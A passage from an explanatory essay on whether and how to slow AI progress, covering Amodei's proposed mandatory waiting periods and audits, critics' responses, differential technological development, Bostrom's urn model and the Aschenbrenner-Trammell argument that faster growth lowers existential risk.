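Amodei now wants Congress, which the Democrats take over in January, to make such measures compulsory. He proposes five principles. Companies would have to assess the risks of a frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before release. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test models, and evaluators would work inside each company. The waiting period would be 60 to 90 days, instead of Anthropic's 14 days. Regulators could also stop a company from training or using a model if the model's safeguards did not match its abilities. NTV's *Yapay zekada "kontrol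 kaybı" kaygısı. Anthropic'ten beş maddelik yasa önerisi* (2026) reports that he does not want to rely on companies to regulate themselves because a single careless one can endanger the public even if most are careful.

The waiting period is the most novel of these ideas. In Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Anthropic* (2026), Amodei compares it to the control rod of a nuclear reactor, which keeps a chain reaction from running away. If each new model helps to build the next, a 90-day wait would allow at most about four generations a year, however quickly AI did the research. A 60-day wait would allow six, and a 14-day wait would allow 26. The rule would make little difference while a new generation takes many months to build anyway, but a great deal if AI cut that to a few weeks. It would not limit how much each generation improves on the last, so a company might respond by making fewer and larger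 improvements.

Critics disagree about whether this is too little or too much. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn It's Not Enough* (2026). Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI trustworthy but doesn't discuss the officials who could switch it off. He also thinks rules written with the help of the biggest companies would shut out the others. Chan and colleagues, who favour regulation, share part of this worry and note that a badly designed law could let a government slow every company except a favoured one.

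Another common objection is that China would catch up. The blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, replies that most people who want a pause want China to join it, and that the rules safety advocates ask for would reduce the United States' lead by perhaps 1 or 2 percent. A long waiting period would reduce it more. If Chinese companies are six to twelve months behind and do not wait themselves, a 90-day delay would use up a quarter to half of the lead. The actual loss should be smaller, because American companies could keep working with their older models. The newsletter post *America First* suggests that slower American progress would probably also slow open models in other countries, but says this is speculation.

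In the November essay, Amodei also mentioned that Anthropic was improving its security by replacing outside software with programs written in-house, which Claude had made quicker to build. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell the same day in response.

### Preparing without slowing down yet

Chan and colleagues propose preparations that governments could use later if AI progress sped up sharply. Their three priorities are to find out what is happening inside AI companies, develop ways to steer and limit it, and help the rest of society adapt.

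Companies first use their best models internally, so outsiders might not notice a sudden acceleration for some time. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring standard reports on how much research AI does, how quickly algorithms improve, and how companies divide their spending between staff, experiments and AI labour. Those figures would also help settle whether an intelligence explosion is possible. Auditors might examine a model before a company uses it for its own research.

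Governments could limit the pace by capping how much AI abilities may improve in a given period, or by preparing to pause particular work in a data centre. They could also pay for research that the market neglects, such as treatments for diseases of poor countries. They could help society adapt by writing emergency plans for sudden unemployment or a loss of control over AI, and by learning to use AI safely in their own work. Chan and colleagues stress that governments must do all this before an acceleration begins, because ordinary lawmaking would then be too slow. Amodei made the same point earlier in the year in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

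Some preparation can wait for better AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this is true of preparing for very advanced nanotechnology and ways of altering human preferences, because they expect these to arrive late, when AI advisers will be much better. But they think people must deal early with attempts to seize power. A group that took control of a country with the help of moderately good AI would also control the better AI that came later, so others couldn't use it to undo the damage.

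Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will get superintelligence first. Two countries that each fear the other will get it first might agree now that the winner will share power, because most people would prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's resources to a 20 percent chance of everything. Once one country has won, it has little reason to sign. Governments could also postpone a problem until they have better help with it. For instance, they could agree not to send settlers or machines beyond the solar system for now.

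They also suggest ways to slow an intelligence explosion, including starting it sooner. If companies find many improvements to AI software now, fewer will remain when AI takes over the research. The explosion would then be smaller, because a shortage of computing power would stop it earlier, and the fastest year would be less hectic. Starting sooner is nearly the opposite of what Amodei wants. An earlier start makes sense if people will not prepare until they see powerful AI, but it is a bad idea if they are already preparing and need a few more years to finish.

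### Protective technologies first

Bostrom proposed another alternative, differential technological development, in 2002. He argued that societies should try to speed up technologies that reduce risk and slow down those that increase it, whatever happens to the overall pace. Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues developed the idea in 2022. The risk-reducing technologies they described included those that make another technology safer, defences such as vaccines, and substitutes such as clean energy in place of coal.

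The order matters because protection often depends more on slow physical work than the danger does. Chan and colleagues give the example of viruses and vaccines. AI might help design both, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture, deliver and administer a vaccine.

If, for example, a dangerous technology is ten years away and the protection against it is twelve years away, people will be exposed for two years. If AI made everything ten times faster, the exposure would shrink to about ten weeks. But if three of the twelve years consist of trials and manufacturing that AI can't speed up, the protection takes 3.9 years and the danger arrives after one. People are then exposed for 2.9 years, longer than at the old pace. Starting the slow part of the work about three years earlier could prevent this.

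Defenders can keep up with attackers more easily when both work on computers. NTV reports that Anthropic's AI found more than 18,000 security weaknesses in the company's internal networks, and the company can repair many of these without waiting for a factory or a clinical trial. But attackers could use the same AI to look for weaknesses, so it improves security only if defenders get it first.

It is often unclear whether a technology will reduce a danger or add to it. Studying how immune systems respond to mirror molecules could help doctors prepare for mirror bacteria, but better ways of making the molecules could help someone build the bacteria. It is hard to judge which technologies deserve support without a fairly clear idea of the danger.

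### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom imagines invention as drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, grey ones do both good and harm, and a black ball destroys civilisation, as mirror life might. Nobody has drawn a black ball so far, which Bostrom attributes more to luck than to care. If anyone could have made an atomic bomb at home from glass, metal and a battery, civilisation might not have survived the discovery of fission.

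Some inventions that could destroy civilisation might not look dangerous even to their inventors. In 1954 American physicists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that they expected to release the energy of about six million tonnes of TNT. It released the energy of fifteen million tonnes, because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would play almost no part in the explosion. That mistake did not threaten civilisation, but a similar mistake with another invention might.

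In the urn analogy, slowing down helps only if people use the extra time to make inventions safer. Suppose each of the next 1,000 inventions has a 0.01 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is about 9.5 percent, whether people make them over a century or a decade.

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom separates two kinds of risk that speed affects differently. A state risk builds up for as long as people stay in a dangerous situation. The longer a soldier keeps his head above a trench, the more likely he is to be shot, and a world with large nuclear arsenals is more likely to have a nuclear war in a hundred years than in ten. A transition risk comes from a particular step. Running across a minefield twice as fast does not halve the danger, and may increase it because the runner has less time to look where he is going.

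The table combines both kinds. It assumes that precautions remove 90 percent of the risk from each invention if people have a century to develop them, but only 50 percent if they have a decade.

| | 1,000 inventions in 100 years | 1,000 inventions in 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk from each invention, after precautions | 0.001% | 0.005% |
| Risk from all the inventions | 1.0% | 4.9% |
| Total risk if the state risk is 0.1% a year | 10.4% | 5.8% |
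| Total risk if the state risk is 0.01% a year | 2.0% | 5.0% |

The fast path is safer at the higher state risk because the world spends 90 fewer years in danger. At the lower state risk, it is more than twice as dangerous as the slow path, because rushing precautions adds more risk than saving those years removes. The two paths are equally risky when the state risk is about 0.044 percent a year.

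Nobody knows the real figure, but the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord made rough guesses in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. He put the chance that nuclear war, climate change, other environmental damage or a natural disaster would permanently ruin humanity's prospects at about 0.3 percent over the next century, or 0.003 percent a year. That is far below 0.044 percent, so slower progress would be safer. He thought engineered pandemics were about ten times as dangerous as all of those risks together. Including them raises the figure to nearly 0.037 percent a year, close to the point where speed makes no difference, although part of that danger comes from things not yet invented.

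The comparison also assumes that the state risk disappears once people have made all 1,000 inventions, for example because one of them makes nuclear war impossible. Hurrying makes sense only if the period that follows is safer. If the state risk of 0.1 percent continued for the remaining 90 years, the fast path would bring a total risk of about 14 percent over the century, compared with 10 percent for the slow one.

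The other uncertain assumption is that a decade's precautions are worse than a century's. If AI improved precautions as quickly as it produced inventions, a decade's precautions would also remove 90 percent of the risk, and the fast path would be safer in both rows. Whether speed is dangerous therefore depends largely on how much more AI speeds up inventions than precautions.

### The argument that faster growth is safer

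Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and the economist Philip Trammell make the most careful case for faster progress in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024). They conclude that faster technological growth usually lowers the chance that a catastrophe ever destroys civilisation.

Their main argument can be written in terms of state risk. Let A be the level of technology, δ(A) the yearly risk at that level, and v the speed at which technology improves. The accumulated risk is

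∫ δ(A) ÷ v dA

which adds up, over every level of technology, the yearly risk multiplied by the time spent there. Doubling v halves the time at each level and so halves the total. The yearly risk can even rise for a while. If a dangerous period lasts 50 years at 0.2 percent a year, the chance of catastrophe is about 10 percent. If technology moves ten times as fast and the haste triples the yearly risk, the period lasts five years at 0.6 percent, and the chance is about 3 percent.

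Aschenbrenner and Trammell also argue that richer societies will pay more for safety. As people grow richer, an extra dollar of spending means less to them, while staying alive means as much or more. Relative risk aversion measures how quickly the value of extra money falls, and official American guidance puts it at 1.4. At that value, someone who consumes 3.5 times as much, roughly the effect of a century of ordinary technological progress, values an extra dollar about a sixth as much and can therefore give up more of her income for protection. They expect the yearly risk to rise as technology first becomes dangerous and then fall as people spend more on safety. Faster growth would bring the safer period sooner.

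This result depends on governments promptly buying the right amount of safety. Aschenbrenner and Trammell accept that it can fail when policy is bad or when acceleration itself creates risk. History gives some reason to expect bad policy. The United States was much richer in 1965 than in 1925 but had still done almost nothing about lead in petrol. The obstacle was an industry that profited from leaded petrol, and more money did not remove it. Laws and safety tests can also take years to prepare even when the money is available, so if technology improved ten times as fast, wealth might come too late to help. MacAskill and Moorhouse agree that rising incomes tend to make societies more cautious, but expect this to help only if people receive the wealth from AI before AI becomes very dangerous.

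Other critics question the model itself. The philosopher David Thorstad objected to an earlier version, by Aschenbrenner alone, because it tied risk to how much people consume. That fits pollution better than an engineered virus, whose danger comes from what people have learned to make. Ord argued in 2024 that if a future invention will end humanity, faster progress might only make that happen sooner, with no benefit to make up for the lost years.

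The argument also concerns only catastrophes from which civilisation never recovers. It does not show that fast growth would reduce smaller harms, such as loneliness or the loss of beginners' problems in mathematics, because most of those come from the spread of a new technology rather than from staying too long with an old one.

### The cost of delayed cures

Slowing AI would also delay the good it could do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei explains that he feels the urgency himself because his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

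Cancer alone kills about 10 million people a year. If AI eventually prevents 95 percent of those deaths, as Amodei hopes, each year of delay would mean about 9.5 million more deaths, or 0.12 percent of the people now alive. Among people living today, a year's delay would on average save more lives than it lost if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe that killed everyone by more than about 0.12 percentage points. Anyone who also counts future generations would accept a longer delay for a smaller reduction in that risk.

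By this measure, the slow path in the urn example is worse for people alive today even when the state risk is very small. Spending 90 more years lowers the risk from the inventions by about 4 percentage points, an average of about 0.04 points per year. But the first year of extra work probably reduces the risk much more than the ninetieth, so a delay of one or two years could still be worthwhile even if a delay of 90 years is not. Amodei is asking for something closer to the shorter delay.

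The estimate of 9.5 million deaths is also too high for the measures he proposes. Delaying the next model causes deaths only if curing a disease requires that model. Researchers can keep using existing models, and drugs already in clinical trials would not arrive any later. A government could also speed up trials while slowing the training of new models.

But these comparisons are between deaths and extinction, and most of the side effects discussed here are much milder. Few people would delay a cure for cancer by a year to make chatbots less addictive, especially if they could regulate chatbots separately.

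### Looking for harms that nobody can name

Separate regulation and protective technology work only against harms that somebody has identified. A general slowdown has the advantage of giving people more time to notice harms, including ones they did not expect.

The value of a delay depends on how people use it. Amodei's proposed waiting period of 60 to 90 days would restrict the use of a new model to improve its successors, but the public could use the model in the meantime. The period would also be too short to discover an effect that takes years to appear. The compulsory tests he wants concern biology, cybersecurity and loss of control, which are all familiar dangers.

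Ord guessed that unforeseen dangers created by people had about a 1 in 30 chance of ruining humanity's future within a century, which made them as worrying to him as engineered pandemics. The guess may help a government decide how much to spend on general precautions, but it does not show which ones would work.

MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend measures that would help with almost any problem. Civil servants who handle sensitive matters often cannot use the best AI models, so governments could arrange secure access and start training these staff now. Developers could build AI systems that check arguments and make forecasts, and test them before anyone has to rely on them in an emergency. Governments could also agree in advance on a sign that the intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI doing half the work of machine learning researchers. Without an agreed sign, they might never find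 a series of modest advances alarming enough to act on.

Routine measurement can also catch harms that nobody is looking for, as the ozone records from Halley did. An equivalent for AI might be a regular survey of how people spend their time, how well students learn and how much scientists understand of their own fields. It would have to start before the change it was meant to detect, to provide a baseline for comparison.
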